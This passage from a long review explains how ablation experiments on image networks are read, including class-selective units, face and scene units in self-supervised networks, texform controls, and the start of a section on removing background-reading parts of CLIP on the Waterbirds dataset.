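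A double dissociation is still evidence that two sets of parts contribute unequally to two tasks. To count as such evidence, it should hold on average across many lesions of each kind, at several levels of damage, and with tasks that the model learned about equally well. Even then, it does not show that either task has its own mechanism, and neither task had one in Plaut's network.

These experiments do not support naming a part after the task that its loss disrupts. The name "banana unit" has no more support than "Donkey Kong transistor" until someone has tested the unit on tasks that share one feature with naming bananas but otherwise differ. Such tests could start with yellow lemons, grey bananas and curved objects that are not fruit.

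## Removing single units from image classifiers

During the 2010s, researchers found units in image classifiers that respond mainly to dog heads, bicycle wheels or beds, and they often explained a network by showing the pictures that activate such units most. In 2018, two groups switched units off to test whether the selective ones matter. One group found that they matter no more than other units, while the other found that removing a single unit can make a network misclassify many more bedrooms. Both were right because they measured the damage differently. A third paper, in 2020, argued that ablation could not answer the question behind the dispute.

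### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training set. They trained some networks on true labels and others on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, and then removed units one after another in random order. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled photographs, and the five that generalised best withstood this cumulative ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Networks that generalised well seemed to depend little on any one unit, which made it unclear what the highly selective units were for.

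Their class selectivity index starts from a unit's average activity for each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit that averages 3.0 for bananas and 1.0 for the other classes has an index of (3.0 − 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Units with different response patterns can have the same index. With ten classes, a unit that averages 3.0 for bananas, 3.0 for lemons and 0.75 for each of the other eight also gets 0.5, because the nine classes other than bananas still average 1.0. Morcos and colleagues point out a related weakness, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index. They repeated the analysis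 with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes at once, and got similar results.

They then removed one unit at a time from three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map. They measured harm by the rise in test loss, which reflects the network's confidence as well as its mistakes. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective maps tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, selective maps were no more important than unselective ones.

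Pooling the layers could explain part of the negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while ablation did more harm in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, later found a sharper difference between layers. They cumulatively removed feature maps, most selective first, from ten 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet. This did less damage than removal in random order in the early and middle parts of the network, but more in the last part. Selectivity would be expected to matter there, since the last part feeds the class scores.

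Morcos and colleagues set the removed units to zero. They also tried mean ablation on CIFAR-10 networks, and it did more damage than zero ablation. Li and Janson found the reverse in GPT-2 small. Zeros probably did less damage in the image networks because these networks turn every negative activation into zero, so later layers receive zeros all the time and may seldom receive the mean. The best replacement value therefore depends on the network.

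Morcos and colleagues suggested from these results that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying the images that activate them might mislead. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves or textures, and that their conclusion might not extend to such features.

### Scoring each class separately

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but also measured accuracy for each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms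 by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. The drops of 23 and 15 points add up to 38, or about 0.1 points when averaged over 365 classes. These two classes account for about half of the overall loss, but nobody would have noticed their drops from the overall score alone.

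An invented classifier with five equally common classes shows how both findings can hold at once.

| Class | Intact | Without a banana-selective unit | Without an unselective unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Lemon | 80% | 90% | 76% |
| Courgette | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| Hammer | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Saw | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| All classes | 85% | 82% | 81% |

Removing the unselective unit lowers overall accuracy by 4 points, compared with 3 for the selective unit, so the unselective unit is slightly more important by that measure. But removing the selective unit lowers accuracy on bananas by 30 points, compared with 4 for the unselective one. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the AlexNet trained on scenes. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy and the more it reduced accuracy on the class most affected. *Are the High-weight Neurons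 the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which examines the importance of single weights, still cites the two 2018 papers together for these two results.

With 365 classes, removing almost any unit will cause what looks like a large drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class, so Zhou and colleagues needed a control. They removed directions that mix all the units of a layer in random proportions. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single units, which suggests that single units matter more to particular classes than arbitrary directions do. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random sets made a negligible difference. These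 figures may be somewhat too high unless Zhou and colleagues measured the final accuracy on images they had not used to choose the units, as Huang did.

Selectivity was a less reliable guide to which class would lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38.08% of the units in two networks excluded from its training, far better than guessing among 365 classes. A researcher who removes a "banana unit" and tests only bananas may therefore miss the largest effect.

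Per-class accuracy can also mislead, because it counts only the pictures that belong to the class. For example, a unit might respond to bananas and lemons alike but raise only the banana score. Without it, the network labels fewer of either fruit as bananas, so banana accuracy falls and lemon accuracy rises, as in the table. The network may still tell the two apart as well as before. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similar gains in an audio model, where removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop. In Zhou and colleagues' networks, the gains were slight and occurred in classes unrelated to the damaged ones. This explanation therefore seems unlikely for the bed unit. If the unit had merely made the network choose "youth hostel" in doubtful cases, removing it would probably have improved accuracy for similar rooms.

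Newer work often uses finer scores. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) records how much an ablation lowers the true class's score and its margin over the highest-scoring other class, and how often the predicted class changes. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares the accuracy lost on a target class with the accuracy lost on the other classes. It also subtracts the target-class loss caused by a shuffled version of the same edit. For two of the methods it tested, the shuffled edit reduced accuracy on the target class more than the real edit did. Without this control, the accuracy lost on the target class would have made both methods look selective.

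### Training networks without selective units

Zhou and colleagues showed that some trained networks rely on selective units for particular classes. Ablation cannot show that a network has to develop such units in order to recognise those classes, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead. A network normally learns by lowering its classification loss, and they added a term for selectivity:

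$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it; when $\alpha$ is positive, training increases it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting, using CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

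| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | falls by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | falls by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | falls by about 1% |

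Encouraging selectivity did much more harm than discouraging it. In ResNet18, even the weakest setting lowered accuracy significantly, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy fell to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity in single units is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

A network might stay selective despite the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, where the index would not detect it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not just moved from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best combinations hardly changed, so the networks still separated the classes sharply near the output, though not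 in single units. This fits the ablations by Ranadive and colleagues, in which selective units mattered most at the end of the network.

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, later found a limit to the 2020 result. In a 50-layer network on ImageNet, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose steeply during the first pass through the training images and soon fell. A strong penalty on selectivity permanently reduced the network's accuracy if it was applied from the start of training and kept in place, but it made little difference if it was applied only from the second pass onward. Selective units in these layers may therefore be left over from a stage when the network needed them to learn.

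The experiments with a penalty show that networks can recognise images with few selective units. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' ablations, which show that a network with a bed unit relies on it to recognise bedrooms. A lack of selective units therefore does not show that a network lacks stored knowledge. A network with a mean selectivity near zero can still recognise the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and what it has learned about them must be spread over many units.

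### Redundancy and null results

When either of two units is enough, removing one at a time misses both, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate case. A finer measure than accuracy, such as the margin over the strongest rival class, can sometimes reveal them. Suppose two units each add 5 to the banana score, for a total of 10, and the strongest rival class has a score of 4. Removing either unit lowers the margin from 6 to 1 but leaves accuracy the same. Removing both makes the network get every banana wrong. If a later layer used only the larger of the two contributions, removing one unit wouldn't change the margin either.

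*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) measured redundancy of this kind in a group of six neurons that help a language model choose "an" before a vowel. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing a particular pair gave 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well gave 2.20. In another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Removing neurons only one at a time would not have shown whether a neuron in the first group was useless or had a substitute.

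Morcos and colleagues' shuffled labels provide an even clearer case for vision, because they are unrelated to what the images show, so a network that reproduces them must have stored them. Some of their digit networks learned such labels with dropout, which silences a random share of the units at each training step, here 10%, 20% or 30%. After training, removing units up to that share hardly lowered accuracy. Beyond it, accuracy fell much faster than in networks that had learned the true labels. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this, because a network can withstand dropout by keeping just enough copies of what it has memorised. Removing 5% of the units would therefore have had almost no effect on these networks, even though all their correct answers came from memory.

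A null result therefore shows only that the network can do without a part while the others are working, and the part may still carry knowledge. Dropout also changed the results on scenes when Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Removing single units from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit classes, while removing single units from the layer before it did more. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower, so the network stored nearly as much knowledge about scenes, but that knowledge depended much less on any single unit in the last convolutional layer.

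The obvious remedy is to remove units together. In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the 2018 result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many units were removed at once. Choosing the groups is difficult because a layer of 256 units contains 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million sets of three. Experimenters have to select units by selectivity, damage or some other guide, and they may miss the substitutes. Removing larger groups makes this less likely but causes more general damage.

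### What a class-selective unit detects

None of these experiments shows which feature of its class's pictures a selective unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it mainly reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which often carry lettering on a pale surface. Someone who looked only at class accuracy could mistake it for an ambulance unit, though nothing suggests that it stores anything about ambulances. Zhou and colleagues avoided this mistake by looking at the image regions that activate each unit. Such regions can show that the bed unit responds to the bed and not to the wall behind it, but not whether it responds to the shape of a bed or the texture of bedding.

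Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs radar images obscured by a grainy noise called speckle. They found 38 neurons selective for speckle. They then gave another pattern speckle's pixel values but kept that pattern's spatial arrangement. When the grain was fine, 37 of the 38 neurons preferred this pattern to controls with differently distributed values, as they did real speckle. The neurons therefore responded mostly to the distribution of pixel values, a low-level cue. Selectivity for speckle did not identify the neurons that helped to recover the scene. Resetting 36 of the selective neurons to their activity on the clean image slightly worsened the reconstruction, whereas resetting 64 other neurons recovered 44.1% of the accuracy lost to speckle.

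Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating in advance which feature a unit is thought to represent. If some units detect curves, removing them should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the more selective the units are, the larger the drop should be. A rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves in combinations of units, in which case removing such a combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single units. For bananas, researchers would have to specify whether the unit represents the colour, the outline, the texture of the peel or the surrounding fruit bowl.

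The ablations of Morcos and Zhou cannot separate these possibilities because they used ordinary photographs, in which the features of a class occur together. Even a unit that detects smooth peel or fruit bowls could have a high selectivity index for bananas, and removing it could lower accuracy on bananas and little else. The same problem affects units that researchers select with a localizer from brain imaging.

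## Removing face, body, scene and word units from image networks

Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used localizers to find patches of human visual cortex that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. A person with damage to such a patch can lose one ability and keep others. Image networks also contain units with these preferences, and removing them has produced some of the cleanest dissociations in the ablation literature. These results are much harder to attribute to chance than the dissociations in small networks, but it is less clear exactly what the networks lost. In the most thorough of these experiments, the network had learned its features without labels.

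### Faces and objects in one network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise faces, objects, or both. Networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and those trained only on faces did poorly on objects. A network trained on both had the same layers available for each task, and its design did not separate the two. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Nancy Kanwisher, one of the four researchers, said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*.

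To see whether face and object recognition shared filters, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters by importance for each task, lesioned the top-ranked ones for one task at a time, and tested the network on both. The network had developed largely separate systems for faces and objects. According to MIT News, face recognition still used general-purpose processing until its final stages, which were specific to faces.

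Removing filters that rank as important for faces will almost certainly harm face recognition, so the network's remaining ability to recognise objects is more informative.

A clean result for faces does not guarantee one for other categories. Dobs and colleagues also tested other categories, and food and cars separated less than faces did. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports a similar difference between categories in a network whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex. The 50 units that responded most to faces, to bodies or to hands clearly preferred that category. But the top 50 units for each inanimate category responded about as strongly to the other inanimate objects, so removing the "tool units" of such a network would presumably impair much more than tool recognition.

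Researchers still disagree about whether faces need features of their own. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the final layer to tell faces from objects. All five classified over 97% of new pictures correctly. They mistook face-like objects for faces in 13% to 20% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary objects, and did 5 to 8 percentage points worse on upside-down faces than on upright ones. Telling a face from a chair is much easier than telling two people apart, which may explain part of the conflict with Dobs and colleagues, but not all of it, because Zhao and colleagues also report that their networks could learn to recognise individuals when only the final layer was retrained. If they are right, an ablation can remove a network's ability to process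 faces even though the features it removes didn't develop for faces.

### A network trained without labels

The network trained on both tasks had one set of labels for faces and another for objects, and this may have caused it to split. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed this possible cause by training AlexNet on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet without labels.

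Their training method, Barlow Twins, makes two distorted copies of each photograph and runs both through the network. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch of photographs, between output $i$ for one copy and output $j$ for the other. Training then lowers

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each output responds similarly to both copies of a photograph, and the second is small when different outputs carry different information. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The formula contains no categories, so the network only has to find features that persist despite the distortions and together distinguish one photograph from another.

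Prince and colleagues then searched for selective units the way brain-imaging researchers do. They showed the network 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five sets. They checked each comparison with a t-test, which weighs the difference between two averages against the spread of the individual responses. Because a layer has thousands of units, some would pass by chance, so they used a false-discovery-rate correction to limit these to an expected 5% of the units that passed a comparison. Body, scene and word units had to pass the same kind of test, so no unit could belong to two groups.

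A network trained this way has no output for "padlock" or for any breed of dog. So Prince and colleagues froze the network and used ImageNet's 1,000 labels to train a single linear layer (the readout) on top of it. A penalty pushed 85.4% of the readout's weights practically to zero, so that each category drew on few units. This lowered accuracy by less than one point. On average, the right label was among the five highest-scoring ones for 61.5% of pictures (top-5 accuracy). The researchers then set all of one group's units to zero in layers one through seven and tested all 1,000 categories again without retraining.

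Each lesion gives a profile of how much accuracy each of the 1,000 categories lost. The correlation between two profiles averaged 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. If the lesions had merely done general damage, the profiles would have been similar, since fragile categories would have suffered every time. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by 53.2 points in the ten categories that depended on them most, while removing the scene units instead raised it by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose these ten categories using half of the test pictures and measured the losses on the other half, which guards against the selection effect that Huang's split also addressed.

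This evidence is much stronger than the double dissociations in small networks. The pattern held when Prince and colleagues removed only the most selective 1% of the face units in each layer, and when they instead defined face units as those that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to any other category. Removing random units, matched in number in every layer, produced no meaningful differences between categories.

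The more a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it lost when those units were set to zero, with a mean correlation of −0.57 between activity and change in accuracy. This is partly a result of the method. A unit that does not respond already has a value of zero, so setting the face units to zero changes almost nothing for a picture that never activated them. For pictures that did activate them, other units could have made up for the loss, but the drop of 53.2 points shows that they mostly did not.

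### Turning the units on

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tests whether face-selective units are sufficient, as well as necessary, for a model to report a face. Suppressing the top 10% of these units in the vision encoder of the paper's model, Topo-Omni, reduced face identification to nearly zero but left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards their response to faces made the model report a face for nearly every picture, whatever the picture showed.

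The rest of Topo-Omni evidently uses activity in these units as a sign that a face is present. It could do the same if the units detected two dark spots above a bar, because any feature that normally accompanies a face in photographs can indicate one. Artificially activating the units therefore shows how the model uses their output, but not which visual evidence normally activates them.

### Dogs, seat belts and insects

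ImageNet has no "face", "body", "scene" or "word" category, so Prince and colleagues could not know in advance which categories a network would recognize less accurately after they removed its face, body, scene or word units.

| Units set to zero | Categories with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Face | Several breeds of dog; "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene | Certain places, large objects |
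| Word | Insects; "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

Pictures of seat belts and cradles often show people. The network had apparently learned to use the driver's face as evidence for the seat belt, so the face is a shortcut, like the lake behind a duck. The result for dogs is less clear. Dogs have faces, so the network may have lost information about the arrangement of eyes and muzzle, but it could also have lost information about fur.

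Insects are the most unexpected entry. Prince and colleagues note that ImageNet contains few letters and words, so the units that prefer them may mostly be used for other things. They also cite brain research in which a region that responds to written words responds more to insects than to chairs or cars, and suggest that a response to thin-lined objects such as insects could be a precursor to a response to letters. If the word units detect thin lines, the localizer correctly identified units that prefer words, but the name "word unit" is still misleading.

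### What gets through a localizer

A localizer can also pick out units in an untrained network. When Prince and colleagues ran theirs on an AlexNet with random weights, 14.6% of the units in layer fc6, near the end of the network, counted as selective for one of the four categories, compared with 35.7% after training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, had already found face-selective units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights, using pictures of faces and 15 other classes.

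Random weights contain no knowledge of faces, and chance cannot account for 14.6% of a layer's units after the statistical correction. Most of these units do respond more strongly to the pictures in the set, probably because pictures of one category happen to share some simple property. Random networks are sensitive to such properties. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites work in which an untrained convolutional network could repair corrupted images, which implies that its structure alone captures some low-level statistics of natural pictures.

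The remedy is to test the units on a second set of pictures with different statistics. Prince and colleagues used 80 colour pictures per category, with many kinds of object instead of the original set's cars and guitars. Units in the trained network kept their preferences, but units in the untrained network did not. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, ran a similar check on eight larger networks, also trained without labels. Face and scene units in the final stage of every network kept their preferences on two further sets of pictures. Units from earlier stages and from an untrained network lost theirs.

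That finding about earlier stages raises a doubt about the lesions, because Prince and colleagues removed units from the first layer onward, and some of the early ones may have been "face units" for only one set of pictures. But when they removed only the sixth layer's face units, the correlation between activity and damage was nearly the same (−0.60, compared with −0.61 for all layers).

The checks rule out several simple explanations of the units' selectivity. Colour cannot have determined which units passed, because the localizer pictures were grey, though it could still have contributed to the damage, which Prince and colleagues measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The selectivity is also unlikely to be an accident of one set of pictures. But any two sets of face pictures share features such as rounded outlines, smooth shading and the texture of skin and hair. A unit that had learned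 to detect one of these features would pass every check so far.

### A category deficit without a category

A network can show a deficit for one category without having stored any facts about it, if members of the category look alike and the network has developed features for their appearance. The network of Prince and colleagues showed much the same pattern as a stroke patient who can no longer recognise dogs but recognises buildings as well as before. In the patient, a natural diagnosis would be a loss of stored knowledge about dogs. But nothing in the training of the network's features had identified any picture as a dog, and Prince and colleagues stress that "no categorical, semantic, or other domain-specific learning pressures" were involved. The network received no information about barking, so its units cannot store the fact that dogs bark.

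Categories entered this experiment in two places. People had collected ImageNet's photographs by category, mostly with an object in full view, so the pictures were more orderly than what an infant sees. The readout also learned from labels, but the lesions did not change it. After the face lesion, all the weights that tie particular features to a breed of dog were still in place, and only their input was missing. If any part of this system can be said to store knowledge of which features belong to which name, it is the readout.

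A learned visual category is arguably itself a kind of object knowledge. Starting from random weights, the network learned which features occur together in a face, stored the result in its weights, and responded appropriately to faces it had never seen. People who recognise a courgette without knowing its name or how to cook it still know something about courgettes. Janini and Cichy similarly distinguish how a system learns its features from the role those features play. They argue only that general learning is enough to produce category-selective features, which may well go on to serve specialised roles. So the lack of labels in training does not prove that the units are unrelated to object knowledge.

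I think the reply is correct, and it usefully narrows the question to knowledge of what things look like. Such knowledge can be shallow or deep. A unit may respond to a patch of fur in a roughly animal-shaped blob, or only to a recognisable dog. Removing units and testing the network on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish these cases.

### Scrambled pictures and texforms

Pictures that keep some properties of an object and destroy others can help distinguish stored knowledge from low-level cues. Scrambled pictures are the crudest kind. In phase scrambling, the experimenter treats a picture as a sum of light and dark waves of many widths and directions, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its position at random. The scrambled version has the same mix of fine and coarse detail as the original but no shapes. Prince and colleagues required their units to respond more strongly to intact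 faces than to scrambled pictures, which would have ruled out a unit that responded to anything with enough contrast. This is a weak test, though, because a detector for curved edges or for fur would also respond more strongly to the intact picture.

Texforms keep much more of the original picture. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) explains how researchers make them with a model of peripheral vision. The model divides a picture into regions that grow larger with distance from a chosen fixation point. Starting from noise, a program adjusts the pixels until the texture statistics in each region match those of the original. The resulting image keeps the coarse layout and local texture of a rabbit, for example, but has no clear contours, and people cannot tell what it is. How much form survives depends on the size of the regions and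 the fixation point, so a result with texforms strictly applies only to the settings used to make them. For one experiment, the researchers generated about 900 texforms to choose these settings.

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, arranged the features of a trained AlexNet's next-to-last stage on a grid of 20 by 20 map units, so that neighbouring units had similar preferences. They coloured each unit by whether it responded more to animals or to objects, first using the original pictures and then using texforms of them. The two maps had a correlation of 0.93. For maps of preference for big or small things (by real-world size), the correlation was 0.85.

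This network's preference for animals, which might look like stored knowledge, barely depended on whether the animals were recognisable. Maps built directly on pixel values or on an untrained network were not organised this way. The preference depended on texture and coarse form, which the network had to learn to detect. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can therefore show that selectivity was learned, but what the network learned may be a texture.

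Even early visual areas of the brain carry information of this kind. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* reports recordings from monkeys in V1, the first area of visual cortex, and V4, a later area. A classifier trained on neural responses to ordinary pictures also distinguished animals from objects above chance using responses to texforms, though less accurately.

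In Janini and Cichy's networks, face-selective units responded more to texforms of animals than to texforms of objects, and scene-selective units responded most to texforms of big objects. Similarly, removing the face units from Prince and colleagues' network impaired its recognition of animals, and removing the scene units impaired its recognition of large objects. The match is only suggestive because the two studies used different networks and pictures, but it makes texture and coarse form serious candidates for explaining a good part of those losses.

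### Putting texforms into the lesion test

These texform studies measured responses and did not remove any units. Testing a network on texforms after removing units would take some care, because nobody can name a texform. The task would have to be broad, such as telling animals from objects, and guessing would already give 50% accuracy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that chance is 50% and that accuracy on intact pictures is 90% after random ablation and 70% after ablation of the face units. The face units then account for half of the 40 points above chance. On texforms, accuracy after random ablation is 74%, or 24 points above chance. If ablating the face units lowers it to 62%, they again account for half, and most of what they contribute to this task must be texture and coarse form. Comparing the raw losses of 20 and 12 points would wrongly suggest that the units matter less for texforms.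 If accuracy instead falls only to 73%, their contribution depends on something that texforms lack.

The readout may also introduce error. A readout trained on intact pictures may do badly on texforms simply because it was not trained on any, so the experimenter should also train one on texforms and compare the two. In the monkey recordings, researchers similarly trained classifiers on one kind of picture and tested them on the other.

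If removing the units reduced performance only on intact pictures and not on texforms, this would still do little to show that the units carry meaning. Texforms lack sharp contours and three-dimensional shape, both of which are visible properties, so the units might only be detecting those. The result would suggest that the units contribute to processing shape rather than texture, which is only a step closer to stored facts.

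### Curves, empty rooms and cartoon faces

Janini and Cichy also recorded responses to other pictures that separate the cues more finely. In all eight networks, the face units preferred curved textures, such as bubbles, to angular ones, such as metal gratings, and round chairs to angular chairs. The scene units had the opposite preferences. Removing the face units might well make round chairs harder to recognise than angular ones, even though chairs have no faces. If it did, at least some of the damage in the lesion experiments would come from losing units that respond to curves.

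Other results suggest that scene units respond to more than low-level cues. They responded more to pictures of empty rooms than to pictures of the same walls and floors rearranged into a jumble, so they must respond to something about the layout. Familiarity with empty rooms is unlikely to explain this, because they made up only 0.2% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. However, four of the eight networks responded more to several pieces of furniture than to an empty room, whereas the scene region in the brains of 32 volunteers responded more to the empty room.

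The face units responded more to animal faces than to objects, and more to objects that look like faces than to similar objects that do not. They therefore respond to faces across a good deal of variation in texture. But only one network's face units responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four networks' units responded less. Pictures of eyes alone produced a stronger response than objects in four networks and a weaker one in three. The human face region responded more to both cartoon faces and eyes than to objects.

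In these networks, a "face unit" detects something more general than skin and more specific than a curve, but it usually does not respond to a few lines that a child would recognise as a face. This leads to a prediction that ablation could test. If a readout can learn to recognise cartoon faces from such a network at all, it must rely largely on other units, so removing the face units should impair it much less than it impairs recognition of photographed faces.

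## Removing the parts of CLIP that read the background

Prince and colleagues had to work out after the fact which cues their face units responded to. The test is easier when researchers have built a shortcut into the pictures, because they know in advance which cue the model should ignore and can vary it. They can look for the parts of the model that respond to this cue and remove them. If they have found the right parts, the model should do better on pictures in which the cue is misleading. Most ablation tests look for a loss of accuracy, which almost any damage can cause. Random damage can sometimes produce a gain too, but this is less likely.

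### Birds on the wrong background

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned pictures. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption similar and the lists for mismatched pairs dissimilar. If $M_{img}(I)$ is the list for picture $I$ and $M_{txt}(t)$ the list for text $t$, their similarity is

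$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{img}(I),\, M_{txt}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{img}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{txt}(t)\rVert}$$

CLIP can therefore classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. They encode a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a landbird", and CLIP's answer is the label whose phrase is most similar to the picture.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset has 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test pictures (*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). In the training set, the background usually matches the type of bird, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land (*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*,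 2025). In the test set, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, because exactly half the pictures, 2,897, have a mismatched background (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, *Debiasing CLIP*, 2025).

Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on the dataset's pictures, so if it labels a sparrow over a lake a waterbird, it must have learned to associate water with waterbirds from the captions used in pretraining. The wording of the labels may also contribute, because a picture that is mostly water is a reasonable match for text containing the word "waterbird", and the zero-shot procedure does nothing to make CLIP ignore the background.

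A vision model may not use a shortcut that is present in its images. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped its Waterbirds measure because the three vision models it tested (DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP) did not seem to pick up the link between bird and background. Ablating the "background parts" of such a model would not remove a shortcut, because the model would not have learned one.

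### Worst-group accuracy

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model gets wrong most often. Researchers prefer it to overall accuracy, which can hide poor results on one group. One CLIP model, ViT-L, is right on 94.8% of landbirds on land, 93.1% of waterbirds on water, 66.2% of waterbirds on land and 47.7% of landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 47.7%, slightly below what guessing between two labels would give, even though its overall accuracy of 73.1% looks respectable for a model that was never trained on the task.

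Worst-group accuracy depends on one group, which may be small, so mislabelled pictures affect it more than they would an overall score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also tests its method on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The worst group can also change during an experiment. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakens a shortcut step by step and finds that worst-group accuracy rises and then falls, because a different group that relied more on the removed feature becomes the worst. A fall in the score can therefore mean that the ablation removed too much of the shortcut.

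### A picture as a sum of contributions

To find the parts of CLIP that respond to the background, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, made use of the running total to which every layer of a vision transformer adds its output. Apart from a normalisation step that they handle separately, the final representation is a plain sum. Each attention head's share also splits up by image patch:

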